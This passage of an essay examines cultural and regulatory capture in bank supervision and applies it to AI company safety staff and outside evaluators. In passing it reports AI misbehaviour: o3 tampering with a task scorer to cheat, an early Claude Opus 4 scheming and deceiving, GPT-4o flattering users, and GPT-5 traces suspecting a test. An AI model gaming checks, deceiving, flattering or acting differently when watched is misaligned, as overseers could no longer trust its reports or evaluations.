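Only the last of these remarks is about the banks. The others fit Ayres and Braithwaite's explanation better than any theory of friendship with bankers, because the conflict people wanted to avoid was with their own managers. But avoiding that conflict can still favour a bank. Suppose five examiners each have a doubt about a bank, and each has an 80% chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep quiet is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the manager will probably hear of the problem. If they all follow the same boss's cue, so that either all of them speak up or none do, the chance that all five keep quiet is 80%.

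A weakness of Beim's interviews is that he spoke to people after a disaster, when it was convenient to remember doubts they had been afraid to voice. Still, institutions rarely commission such reports about themselves, and the staff had little to gain by embarrassing their employer in a confidential review. Beim advised the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up, even if some of them turned out to be disruptive.

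Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who specialised in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in the autumn of 2011 as part of an effort to recruit more expert examiners. She worked on its team at Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from the recordings in September 2014.

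Some of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. To help meet a European capital requirement, Santander was to pay Goldman about $40 million to hold some of the shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a time. Michael Silva, the head of the New York Fed's team at Goldman, considered the deal "legal but shady" and intended to challenge the bank about it. The team asked its questions mildly when it met Goldman. Afterwards, one examiner worried about discouraging Goldman from disclosing such deals in future, and suggested telling the bank that the team's curiosity was not a criticism.

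That conversation is better evidence than most because an examiner tells colleagues the reason for being gentle, with no public to impress. The aim was to keep Goldman sharing information, and it had little to do with liking anyone there. This judgment may even have been correct, since nobody on the team seems to have thought that the deal broke the law. But the New York Fed had legal powers to demand information from Goldman. If its examiners soften their questions to keep a bank talking, they give up some of the benefit of those powers.

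The other dispute was about conflicts of interest. Goldman had advised one energy company on its sale to another in which Goldman owned a large stake. Segarra examined how the bank handled such conflicts and concluded that it had no firm-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance. Silva disagreed. Segarra says he pressed her to change her finding and that she lost her job because she refused. In one recording, a manager tells her that he does not question her knowledge and that the problem is how other people perceive her.

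The Conversation's *Banking tail often wags the Fed's regulatory dog* presents as fact that the Fed dismissed Segarra for refusing to water down her criticism of Goldman. The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision, and said that it based personnel decisions on performance alone and gave employees several ways to raise concerns. Goldman said that it had long had policies on conflicts of interest. Segarra's manager may have complained about her manner because she was right and inconvenient, because she was hard to work with, or both. Extracts from 46 hours of conversation cannot show how she behaved during the rest of her seven months at the Fed.

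Segarra sued in October 2013 under a law that protects employees of banking agencies who report violations. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014 because the Fed guidance she relied on was advisory, so breaching it did not violate a law or regulation. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Neither court decided whether Goldman's policy was adequate or why Segarra lost her job.

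The recordings do show that managers judged an examiner partly on tact. An examiner who hears this learns that she may lose some of her colleagues' goodwill over a finding even if nobody disputes the facts behind it. She can still report serious problems, but she has a reason to object only to those.

### Reviewing a colleague's model

A safety researcher who tests a model before release works with the people who built it and will work with them on the next one. They know who objected. If she asks for another week, they may have to cancel a launch they have spent months preparing, so her position resembles that of the slow cashier. Most of the people the model might harm will never know she had a choice.

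An AI safety researcher's position is in one respect harder than a bank examiner's, because she may have the same boss as the team that wants to release the model.

OpenAI has given one of the more candid accounts of how a company handled such an objection. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. In an explanation published the following week, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly "off". Formal evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, so the company released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

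The testers in this episode did speak up, so it is not evidence that anyone kept quiet to please a colleague. The company's managers may simply have trusted numbers over impressions, which is usually sensible. But the episode shows which objections are most exposed to social pressure. A tester who says that a model feels wrong, without a failed evaluation to point to, is asking colleagues to delay their work because they trust her judgement. If she turns out to be mistaken, they may trust it less next time. OpenAI said that in future it would let such concerns block a release even when the measurements looked good.

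The original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a clearer example of pressure. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. One person told the newspaper that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team responsible for testing said that the schedule had been tight and that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

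The testers apparently finished their tests, and nobody has shown that they missed a serious danger because they hurried. But once the invitations have gone out, all their colleagues can see who is causing a delay. A researcher who found a clear danger would probably still report it. But she has a much stronger incentive to see an unclear result as acceptable than she would have had a month earlier, when asking for more tests would have inconvenienced nobody.

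Colleagues can also push a reviewer towards strictness. If a safety team expects its members to find problems, a researcher who approves a model too easily will lose standing with her closest colleagues. Anthropic has gone further by setting up a team, called Alignment Stress-Testing, to look for flaws in the company's own safety methods and arguments. In October 2025 the company published this team's review of an internal report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage its work. Members of such a team are expected to object, so they do not have to justify doing so and would have more to explain if they never did.

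The supermarket results suggest that it matters where these reviewers sit and whom they see most. Safety researchers who work as a team and report their findings jointly should find it easier to object than they would if the company placed one on each product team. Researchers on separate product teams would know more about the products, but each would be the only person in her meetings with a reason to slow things down. A company that has tried both arrangements could compare how many concerns its staff raised under each, and how many they later withdrew without new evidence.

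### Evaluators who need to be invited back

METR, a California non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, is among the best-known outside evaluators. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. This removes the most direct financial motive for pleasing them, but METR still needs their cooperation. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had no legal right to see a model before release, so a company that disliked its report could have declined to invite it again.

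METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because it drew on sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. A company with that power can remove more than trade secrets. Even if OpenAI asked for no substantive changes, METR's staff knew while writing that OpenAI would have to approve every sentence.

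Readers of the GPT-5 report can make some allowance for this agreement because METR disclosed it, but they cannot see what an evaluator chose to leave out of the first draft. The same problem affects evaluators who have no such agreement but hope to test the next model.

Evaluators have nevertheless published findings unwelcome to the companies. In April 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat in 1% to 2% of its attempts at METR's tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scored its work. METR also complained that it had too little time and information to test the model properly. A month later Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published this advice in its own report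 on the model.

Both cases count against the idea that evaluators cannot risk criticising companies. But neither criticism did the company much harm. METR's finding did not stop the release of o3, and Anthropic could say that it had largely fixed the fault Apollo found before it released the finished model. A harder test would come if an evaluator publicly advised against releasing a finished model just before its launch. If the company invited that evaluator back for the next model, other evaluators would have good reason to think they could do the same.

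### What a distant reviewer would miss

People who work in finance tend to defend close contact between regulators and firms. Consultants interviewed 73 people in the United States, Canada, Britain and Asia in 2015 for *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (2016), published by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Most did not believe that capture was a persistent or harmful feature of financial regulation, and only one thought the industry could capture its regulators. Most agreed that personal relationships mattered, but they also mentioned the quality of the arguments. They generally thought more contact led to better regulation. One asked how regulators could avoid burdening the industry unnecessarily "without speaking to someone in the industry".

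Only 22 of the 73 interviewees were regulators, and the rest worked for the kinds of firms that regulators oversee. If Kwak is right about how capture works, we would also expect few people to notice it in themselves. But their practical point does not depend on their being impartial. Firms know far more about their business than regulators do, and some of that knowledge is not in any document a regulator would think to request. One interviewee thought that capture came in cycles, with regulators and firms socialising when markets were calm and regulators overreacting after a crisis. If so, the amount of contact may depend more on recent events than on what good supervision requires.

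Kwak accepts much of this. He writes that the close, repeated dealings that make cultural capture possible may also help regulators and firms share information and cooperate, and he doubts that anyone could or should remove the human element from them. He also cites work by Nolan McCarty suggesting that an agency may learn more from a firm's behaviour when the two want similar things. The Conversation partly blames the removal of experienced examiners for supervisors' failure to catch JPMorgan's "London Whale" trading losses in time.

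In AI the case for closeness is at least as strong, because an evaluator who uses only the public version of a model cannot see how the company trained it. For its GPT-5 report, METR got access to the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working through a problem before answering. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about the model's training, including whether the company had done anything that might make the traces misleading. Some traces contained text saying that METR was probably testing the model. An outsider who saw only the model's answers might not have realised that its good behaviour could be a response to being tested.

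METR got this information under the same agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its report. The agreement was probably worth making, since METR could disclose that condition and readers learned things they otherwise wouldn't have. A similar agreement is harder to justify if the evaluator doesn't disclose the terms, or softens a finding to protect access and then never uses that access to publish anything the company would have preferred to keep quiet.

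## Why cultural capture is hard to prove

An evaluator may soften a finding because she likes the people at the company, hopes to work there, or has heard a good argument from them. Her report reads the same in all three cases. Kwak conceded this difficulty when he proposed his theory in 2014. In his account, social influence acts mostly on beliefs that already have some support, making people quicker to adopt them and slower to give them up. An investigator therefore can't rule out cultural capture by finding good reasons for a regulator's belief, or prove it by finding that the regulator is friendly with bankers.

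Material capture is also hard to prove, because officials always give some other reason for what they do. But money and job offers tend to leave records, while friendship and admiration mostly do not.

### The Goldman emails

Some readers liked the theory but asked how anyone could prove it. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) replied by fully conceding the "identification problem", the economists' name for the difficulty of isolating one cause when several would produce the same data. He wrote that it is hard to find out how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. But he considered an email from inside the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) conclusive evidence of cultural capture.

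The email concerned ABACUS, an investment Goldman Sachs sold in 2007. Its value depended on mortgage securities, and Goldman did not tell investors that a hedge fund betting against those securities had helped choose them. In 2010 the SEC sued Goldman and one fairly junior employee, Fabrice Tourre, and Goldman settled for $550 million. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, had wanted to pursue senior executives too, but colleagues and the head of enforcement opposed him. The journalist Jesse Eisinger published the story in 2016, using information from Kidney. In the email, Reid Muoio, who led the SEC's work on complex mortgage securities, wrote of "good people who have done one bad thing".

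Kwak read this as Muoio's sympathy for a whole class of defendants he saw as people like himself. Kidney had a similar worry at the time and emailed colleagues to warn of the risk that "we adopt the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". Kwak thought those colleagues wanted to feel part of a sophisticated club, whether or not they wanted jobs on Wall Street.

These emails are better evidence than a list of lenient decisions, because they record how officials talked about a case while they were deciding it. But the idea that Muoio thought the defendants were "like us" is Kwak's interpretation. A lawyer might write the same things about first offenders in any trade. To rule that out, we would need to know how Muoio wrote about defendants he had little in common with. Kidney's warning, like Olney's letter about the railroads, shows only what one observer expected.

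The emails also don't show whether sympathy changed the decision. Kwak acknowledged the argument that the SEC would have lost the broader case, but said he could not judge it. He claimed only that the prospect of losing was not the sole factor. He also wrote that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", which strictly means that each has more than one sufficient cause. If that was true of ABACUS, the SEC would have spared the senior executives even if Muoio had felt no sympathy for them.

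### Other routes to the industry's view

In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak recalled that the hard part of writing his paper was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". He returned to ideology in *Incentives and Ideology* (2014), a response to the law professor Adam Levitin. While he chaired the Fed, Alan Greenspan said repeatedly that private regulation restrained excessive risk-taking far better than government regulation did. He had belonged to Ayn Rand's free-market circle in the 1950s, three decades before he took over the Fed, so his agreement with the banks can be explained without cultural capture.

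Other officials are harder to classify. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed to consider regulating derivatives that banks traded privately. Lawrence Summers, then deputy Treasury secretary, called to object. According to one of Born's senior staff, he said he had thirteen bankers in his office who predicted the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. This account fits several explanations. Summers may have deferred to the bankers because they impressed him, he may have already agreed with them and mentioned them to add weight to his view, or he may have thought that people who traded derivatives knew what would disrupt the market.

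An agency may also look captured when it is carrying out the policy of elected politicians, who are entitled to instruct it. Kwak recalls that French peasants before the Revolution said their troubles would end "if only the King knew", and argues that in Washington the people in charge did know. The 1999 law that let commercial and investment banks combine passed the Senate by 90 votes to 8 and the House by 362 to 57, and President Clinton signed it. Politicians can also change an agency's outlook by changing its staff. A reader's comment under Kwak's 2016 post quotes James Coffman, an earlier contributor to the blog, who described deregulators taking charge of agencies, removing career regulators from management and promoting people who agreed with them.

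Kwak thinks that industry helps shape ideology. Financial firms pay for research, publicity and lobbying that favour their view, and one industry body published a report claiming that new regulations would make the American economy almost 3% smaller. In his interview with ProMarket, he called part of this "idea laundering", because a report carries more weight in Congress with a think tank's letterhead than with a bank's. An official could absorb the industry's view from such reports without meeting a banker. That would be industry influence that doesn't depend on friendship or a shared identity.

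An agency can also end up with a biased view because it has too much to read. Kwak cites the law professor Wendy Wagner, who calls this "information capture". American agencies have to take account of everything that people submit to them, so an industry can bury them in complex material that nobody else has the resources to answer. A conscientious official with no feelings about the industry would still see mostly its side. Lenient decisions can also result from self-interest, ordinary incompetence or the industry being right, so most of them have several adequate explanations. Kwak gave ProMarket the example of the "qualified mortgage", a category exempt from some of the post-crisis rules. Regulators defined it so broadly that it covered about 95% of mortgages. He said it was impossible to determine whether an individual case like this one was cultural capture.

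Safety staff at an AI company could come to share their employer's outlook in similar ways. A researcher may have believed for years that careful people should build powerful AI. She may just be following her managers' policy, or reading internal documents that leave out what outsiders have found.

### What Carpenter asks for

*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) argued that scholars had accepted rather weak evidence for every kind of capture. Several generations of scholars had shown that agencies' decisions tended to match what an industry wanted, but few had shown that capture was the reason. The agency might have been representing the industry as one legitimate interest among others, or responding to real differences between firms, or the industry and the public might have wanted the same thing.

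Carpenter's earlier paper "Protection without Capture" (2004) shows how an honest drug regulator can look captured. It models a regulator that learns about each drug while reviewing it and responds to patients' demands. The regulator hurries to approve the first drug for a disease because patients have no alternative. Later drugs for the same disease wait longer. The first firm is therefore protected from competitors for a time, as it would be if it had bought the regulator's favour.

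Carpenter and Moss criticise a similar inference by the economist Kip Viscusi. Large firms stopped asking for changes to the American limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and Viscusi presumed that they now valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that regulations can also survive through inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law. They compare such evidence to a bitter quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which makes the son a reasonable suspect but is not enough to convict him.

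To make a stronger case, an accuser has to say what would have happened without the industry's influence. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the law professor Cary Coglianese points out that lobbying is visible, but influence is the difference between what the regulator did and what it would have done otherwise. Who gained or lost also depends on what the outcome is compared with. An industry that talks a regulator down from a rule costing tens of billions of dollars to one costing billions has gained compared with the first proposal, but not compared with no rule. The public may not have lost anything if the first proposal would have cost far more than it was worth.

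In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested comparing an agency's conduct with what the legislature intended, then asking whether industry pressure or something else explains any departure. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent to legislative intent is the company's own published commitments about testing and release. A departure from those is observable but an imperfect sign of capture, because the company wrote the commitments and can rewrite them, and staff may have had a good reason for an exception.

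Carpenter also wants scholars to be more concrete about the mechanisms of capture, and Kwak does this well, naming three and describing how each works. But the evidence for the mechanisms comes from different people than the evidence for the outcome. Experiments show that group identity, status and relationships affect how strangers share money or how fast cashiers work, while the agencies' history includes decisions that favoured banks. Nobody has observed one of these mechanisms changing a major decision about financial regulation. The Dutch surveys of supervisors come closer, but they can't show what the same people would have done if they had identified less with the banks. Carpenter accepts that careful observational research can support "qualified claims of capture". Kwak's claim that social influence probably helped is of that kind, though the evidence for it still falls short of what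 Carpenter asks for.

### How a staff comes to agree

Suppose an anonymous survey finds that 80% of the safety staff at an AI company share their employer's outlook. The company could have reached that figure entirely by hiring people who already agreed (selection), by changing the minds of people who did not (conversion), or by losing them (attrition). With invented numbers:

| | Selection | Conversion | Attrition |
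|---|---|---|---|
| People hired | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Agreed when hired | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Came to agree later | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Doubters who left | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Staff now | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Agree now | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Share who agree | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The survey results are the same in every column, but opinions changed only in the conversion column. A safety researcher is cognitively captured only if her own judgement has changed, so the selection and attrition columns contain no captured researchers. Culture may still have affected who was hired and who left. Managers may prefer to hire people who remind them of themselves, and doubters may leave because their colleagues have become cold. The company would then have a one-sided staff, whose members would still hold the opinions they arrived with.

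A survey of new recruits would identify the selection column, where 80% agree on their first day, compared with 50% in the other two columns. It would not distinguish conversion from attrition, because newcomers are evenly divided in both columns and longer-serving staff mostly agree. Personnel records would help, because they would show that 45 of the 120 people in the attrition column have left. But people leave for many reasons, so high turnover means little unless we know what the leavers thought.

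Of the people who had doubts when hired and still work at the company, 30 out of 50 now agree in the conversion column, compared with none out of 15 in the attrition column. The most useful study would therefore follow individuals from the day they joined and keep asking their views after they left.

In practice all three processes probably happen together. For example, a company might hire 100 safety staff, 60 of whom agree with it. Of the 40 doubters, 12 change their minds and 10 leave. The company then has 90 safety staff, of whom 72 agree, which is again 80%. If the conversions came first, they raised agreement from 60% to 72%, and the departures added 8 percentage points. If the departures came first, they raised agreement from 60% to about 67%, and the conversions added about 13 points. The share of the increase attributed to conversion therefore depends on the order of events.

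Asking staff whether they have changed their minds would be easier but less reliable, because people remember their own past opinions poorly. In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on busing pupils to integrate schools. Some then discussed the subject with a well-prepared student who argued the other side and won many of them over. When asked to recall their original answers, they remembered views much closer to their new ones. If 20 of the 30 converts at the AI company made the same mistake, 70 people would tell a survey that they had always agreed and only 10 that they had changed their minds, so most of the conversion would look like selection.

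Even a survey on an employee's first day may come too late, because someone who wants to work at an AI company may read its publications, befriend its staff and adopt its views before she applies. A study could detect this by starting with students and following those the company hires, those it rejects and those who never apply. The most informative comparison would be between applicants who were narrowly accepted and those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should start out similar. If the first group later moved towards the company's outlook and the second did not, the job would be the likely cause. Few companies hire enough safety researchers in a year to make the comparison precise, though several could pool their records.

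### Conversion or learning

Showing that the job changed a researcher's mind would not prove capture, because the job also gives her evidence that outsiders lack. If that evidence favours the company's view, it would be unreasonable for her not to move towards it.

In principle, we could measure capture as the part of a researcher's change of mind that the evidence does not justify. Say she arrives thinking her company's safety methods are as likely to be adequate as not. She then sees test results that are twice as likely if the methods are adequate as if they are not. Her odds should move from 1:1 to 2:1, or from 50% to about 67%. If she ends up at 90%, which is odds of 9:1, something else has moved her the rest of the way. But a colleague might argue that the results are nine times as likely if the methods are adequate, in which case 90% is exactly right. One of the main disagreements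 in AI safety is how much a good test result proves, so we cannot use this calculation to tell whether she is captured until much of the technical argument is settled.

*Regulatory Capture* offers a way around this by defining a captured regulator as one who is persuaded by who makes an argument rather than by its merits. A listener may have good reason to trust a speaker, so the definition works best where she can check the argument herself. If a researcher has the full data and still finds the same analysis more convincing when it comes from a colleague, the colleague's identity is influencing her more than it should.

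Disagreement between companies could also help. Some AI companies have argued for letting anyone download their models, while others have argued that this is too dangerous for the most capable ones. If recruits at each company moved towards their employer's position on the same general question, they could not all be moving towards the truth. They might be learning from different evidence, but then their views should converge once they shared it. This method doesn't work for claims the companies agree on, such as the claim that one company would achieve little by slowing down alone.

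A researcher can also reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion because of what her company chooses to measure. If it runs many tests for misuse and few for deception, she will see few signs of deception. Correcting her misplaced confidence would require different tests, not more distance from her friends on the product team.

### Attempts to measure it

Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite made an early attempt to measure capture in "In and Out of the Revolving Door" (1992), a study of government inspectors of Australian nursing homes. They found that capture consisted of three distinct attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' problems in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. An inspector could show one without the others. They found only weak evidence that the revolving door between government and industry explained these attitudes.

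The result suggests that measuring one of these attitudes is not enough to establish the others. An inspector who sympathises with a struggling home may understand its situation correctly and still enforce the rules. Similarly, a safety researcher may feel strongly attached to her company and understand why a delay would hurt it, but still insist on one.

*Cultural capture among regulators* (*Regulation & Governance*, 2025) is a systematic review of 39 studies. It found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms, which suggests that scholars have often meant different things by the term. The review groups them under five headings: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Two of Kwak's mechanisms, identity and relationships, fit easily under these headings, but status has no heading of its own. The review defines cultural capture as social and psychological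 processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviour towards those of the people they regulate and sideline other viewpoints.

The review also proposes 33 new behavioural indicators for studying the five concepts. An observer can record behaviour directly, whereas Veltrop and de Haan's survey of attitudes relied on supervisors to describe themselves. In an AI company, an observer might record how much of the week safety staff spend with the product team, whether they came from the same few universities and laboratories, and whose advice they ask for when a result is unclear. These are easy to count, but they are conditions for capture rather than proof of it, since a researcher who spends every day with the product team may still have excellent judgement.

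A log of safety concerns would provide more direct evidence about capture. It could record who raised each concern, how serious they thought it was, and what new evidence they had when they dropped it. Dropping a concern after a new experiment would suggest that staff had learned something, but repeatedly dropping concerns just before a launch, without new evidence, would suggest that they were avoiding conflict. The log would still include only the concerns staff were willing to write down, and they might write down fewer once they knew someone was counting the entries.

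Any such indicator must be validated against an outcome that matters independently. For bank supervisors, this could be losses that a stricter examination would have caught. For AI safety staff, it could be faults that appeared after release but had already shown signs in earlier tests. If teams with high scores on an indicator missed more of these faults than equally skilled teams with low scores, the indicator would be picking up a real weakness. Without validation, a high score shows only that a team fits the theory's description of a captured team.

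Asking people which agencies are captured is not a reliable test. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, a study of rule-making at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups tended to call a process captured when they had not got their way. People who lose an argument inside an AI company may also be quick to call the winners captured, and the winners may be as quick to deny it.

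Close observation can show where a belief came from and which alternatives people stopped discussing, which a count would miss. In *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, Li (2023) used an ethnographic study of digital trade rules to trace how lobbyists' ideas became official ones. Lobbyists extended ways of thinking that trade officials already used, and the officials then wrote the new versions into their research and into law. The apparent consensus hid other interests and possible policies. Such a study is less able to show that the officials would have rejected the same ideas if someone other than the lobbyists had proposed them.

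### Whether the theory can be wrong

Critics can fairly ask what evidence would count against a theory that is so hard to prove. Kwak replied that we should not dismiss cultural capture as untestable, because guarding only against bribery and similar practices assumes that other kinds of influence are harmless or not worth preventing. That assumption may be correct, but Kwak wanted people to reach it "consciously, not by default".

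This is a good argument for taking precautions that require little money or effort, but it is not evidence that any particular agency or company is captured. On its own, it would justify guarding against any imaginable influence. Cultural capture deserves more attention than most such influences because experiments have shown that its components affect behaviour.

The theory is also easier to test across many examiners than in a single case. For example, some agencies rotate bank examiners on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well they get on with the bank. If relationships make examiners lenient, their ratings should become more generous the longer they stay, then stricter when a newcomer takes over. An experienced examiner might give better ratings because she understands the bank better, but then her ratings should also predict its later losses more accurately than the newcomer's. It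 would count against the theory if ratings did not become more generous over time, or if they became both more generous and more accurate. None of these results would show whether a particular examiner had been lenient with a particular bank.

Supporters can make the theory unfalsifiable by counting opposite reactions as evidence for it. Buiter treated Wall Street's praise for the Fed as a symptom of capture, but if Wall Street had complained, he could have said that even the Fed's generosity did not satisfy it. Similarly, a critic of an AI company might take a researcher's agreement with her employer as proof of capture, and her denial that she is captured as proof that the capture is unconscious. To avoid this, a critic would have to say in advance what an uncaptured researcher would do differently.

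The theory applies to critics too. Kwak mentions that some people accuse the Environmental Protection Agency of being captured by environmental groups, although the agency has a reputation for resisting industry. A safety researcher whose friends all consider the AI companies reckless is also under social pressure, and may lose those friends if she decides a model is safe. Social influence shapes many beliefs on both sides, but that doesn't make them false. People often hold true beliefs for poor reasons, so even a complete history of how a researcher came to trust her company's safety methods would not show whether the methods work.

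## What the record shows about safety staff and their employers' views

Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after record of safety staff's beliefs for more than a few individuals, and surveys comparing company staff with independent researchers are scarce. Most of the record is weaker evidence, namely how staff behaved when their company did something controversial and what they and their critics say about working there.

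### Beliefs written down in advance

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published his views on AI risk shortly before he joined Anthropic, so they can be compared with any he expresses later. In November 2025 he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, after almost seven years, to help design the character and values of Anthropic's Claude models. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he saw a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in such a catastrophe. He thought that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try.

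Carlsmith also already accepted parts of his future employer's outlook. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He did not think it should shut down on its own, because some rivals would carry on regardless. If he still holds these views after five years at the company, the job won't be the reason. A fall in his estimate of the danger, or a new confidence in the company's plans, would be better evidence of the job's influence. Even then, we would have to ask what he had learned, and he sensibly declined to rule out learning something that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views.

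He expected to be substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. This was an outsider's impression, and it leaves open whether his colleagues had arrived less worried or become so after joining. Few of them published a comparable record of their views when they joined. He was also probably not a typical recruit, since he announced his new job with a long list of misgivings about his employer.

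In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, ran the best-known survey of safety researchers' beliefs. He asked two questions of about 117 people who worked on AI's long-term risks, and 44 answered. The median answer was a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that this would happen because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. The survey had too few respondents to compare one employer with another, and it is now mostly of historical interest because many of today's safety staff had not yet entered the field.

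A rough calculation shows how large a useful survey would have to be. Suppose company staff put the risk at 20% on average and independent researchers at 30%, and that answers within each group have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of people needed in each group is:

2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 10² ≈ 98

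The companies now employ enough safety staff between them for a survey to make this comparison, but none from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so. Such a survey would have to ask about each claim in the employer's outlook as well as the size of the danger, because a researcher could give a high estimate of the danger and still agree with her employer about everything else.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

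The change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides a different kind of test, because the company publicly reversed its position after some of its staff had spoken about the old one. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic said it would pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the company kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the most demanding future ones, such as security strong enough to stop theft by a state, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of non-binding safety goals.

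The change made the policy consistent with the belief that a company would achieve little by slowing down alone. If safety staff believed in the pledge while it was company policy and stopped believing in it when the company did, without any new evidence, that would look a lot like capture.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He accepted that many people had taken the old policy for a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, replied in a comment that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He said they compared it to the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast as he sailed past the Sirens.

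In one such written exchange, Habryka reminded Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, that he had earlier rebuked someone for suggesting that the policy left it unclear when the company would pause. Hubinger answered that he had been describing what the policy said at the time and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change it. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. Hubinger was right about the text, but the original question was about what Anthropic would do, which depended on whether its leaders would keep the policy once it became expensive.

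None of this shows that Hubinger changed his mind about pausing. He says he always expected responsible scaling policies to work mainly by turning into regulation, and that he expects less of them now because such regulation has become extremely unlikely. His 2023 post did make that argument, although its title, "RSPs are pauses done right", suggests how important pausing was to it. Another early defence of these policies, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, also said that voluntary action by companies would not be enough. His earlier view and the change in politics therefore explain his defence of the new policy fairly well.

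That explanation doesn't cover the unnamed employees in Habryka's account, who seem to have given outsiders a firmer assurance than the policy did. The policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second also allowed this if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The employees may not have kept up with the changes. They may also have wanted the promise to be firm because that made it easier to justify working there. Cognitive dissonance would predict this, but the evidence for it is one critic's memory of private conversations.

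Karnofsky's case comes closest to a complete before-and-after record. In 2023, while working outside Anthropic, he helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing to change its policy the following month. His views may have changed less than those dates suggest, since METR's first post on the idea already said that a company might carry on if its rivals did, and Karnofsky says he never thought that careful companies should slow down alone. One reader of his earlier writing found enthusiasm for "conditional pausing" and cited a report as evidence of inconsistency, but another found an escape clause in the same report. Karnofsky does say he changed his mind on one point, because experience convinced him that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought.

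His ties to the company also predate his job there. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and by 2023 he had a financial interest in the company through her. Family, money, prior belief and practical experience could all have led him to his position, so his case can't show which of them mattered. It is fairly good evidence that the job did not convert him, because most of these influences came first.

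Karnofsky also disagrees with his employer in places. Anthropic justifies the new policy as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies need to be careful together because each would fall behind by being careful alone. He does not see the race as a coordination problem, because he believes some companies would treat any rival's pause as an opportunity. He also agrees with the statement that "we can't leave this up to the companies", which conflicts with the idea that Anthropic's own commitments are a sufficient safeguard. One of his readers wished this sentence had appeared earlier on the page.

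### Judging a model when the answer is expensive

Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been forced to pause, possibly for years, if it found that a model had reached the next level of danger. Its leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching such levels within two years. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to get rid of the pressure.

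This resembles the moral seduction of auditors, and the evidence was unclear enough to allow it. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of a model helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. One of these two conclusions would have been extremely expensive, and while the evidence is this unclear, staff can reach either in good faith.

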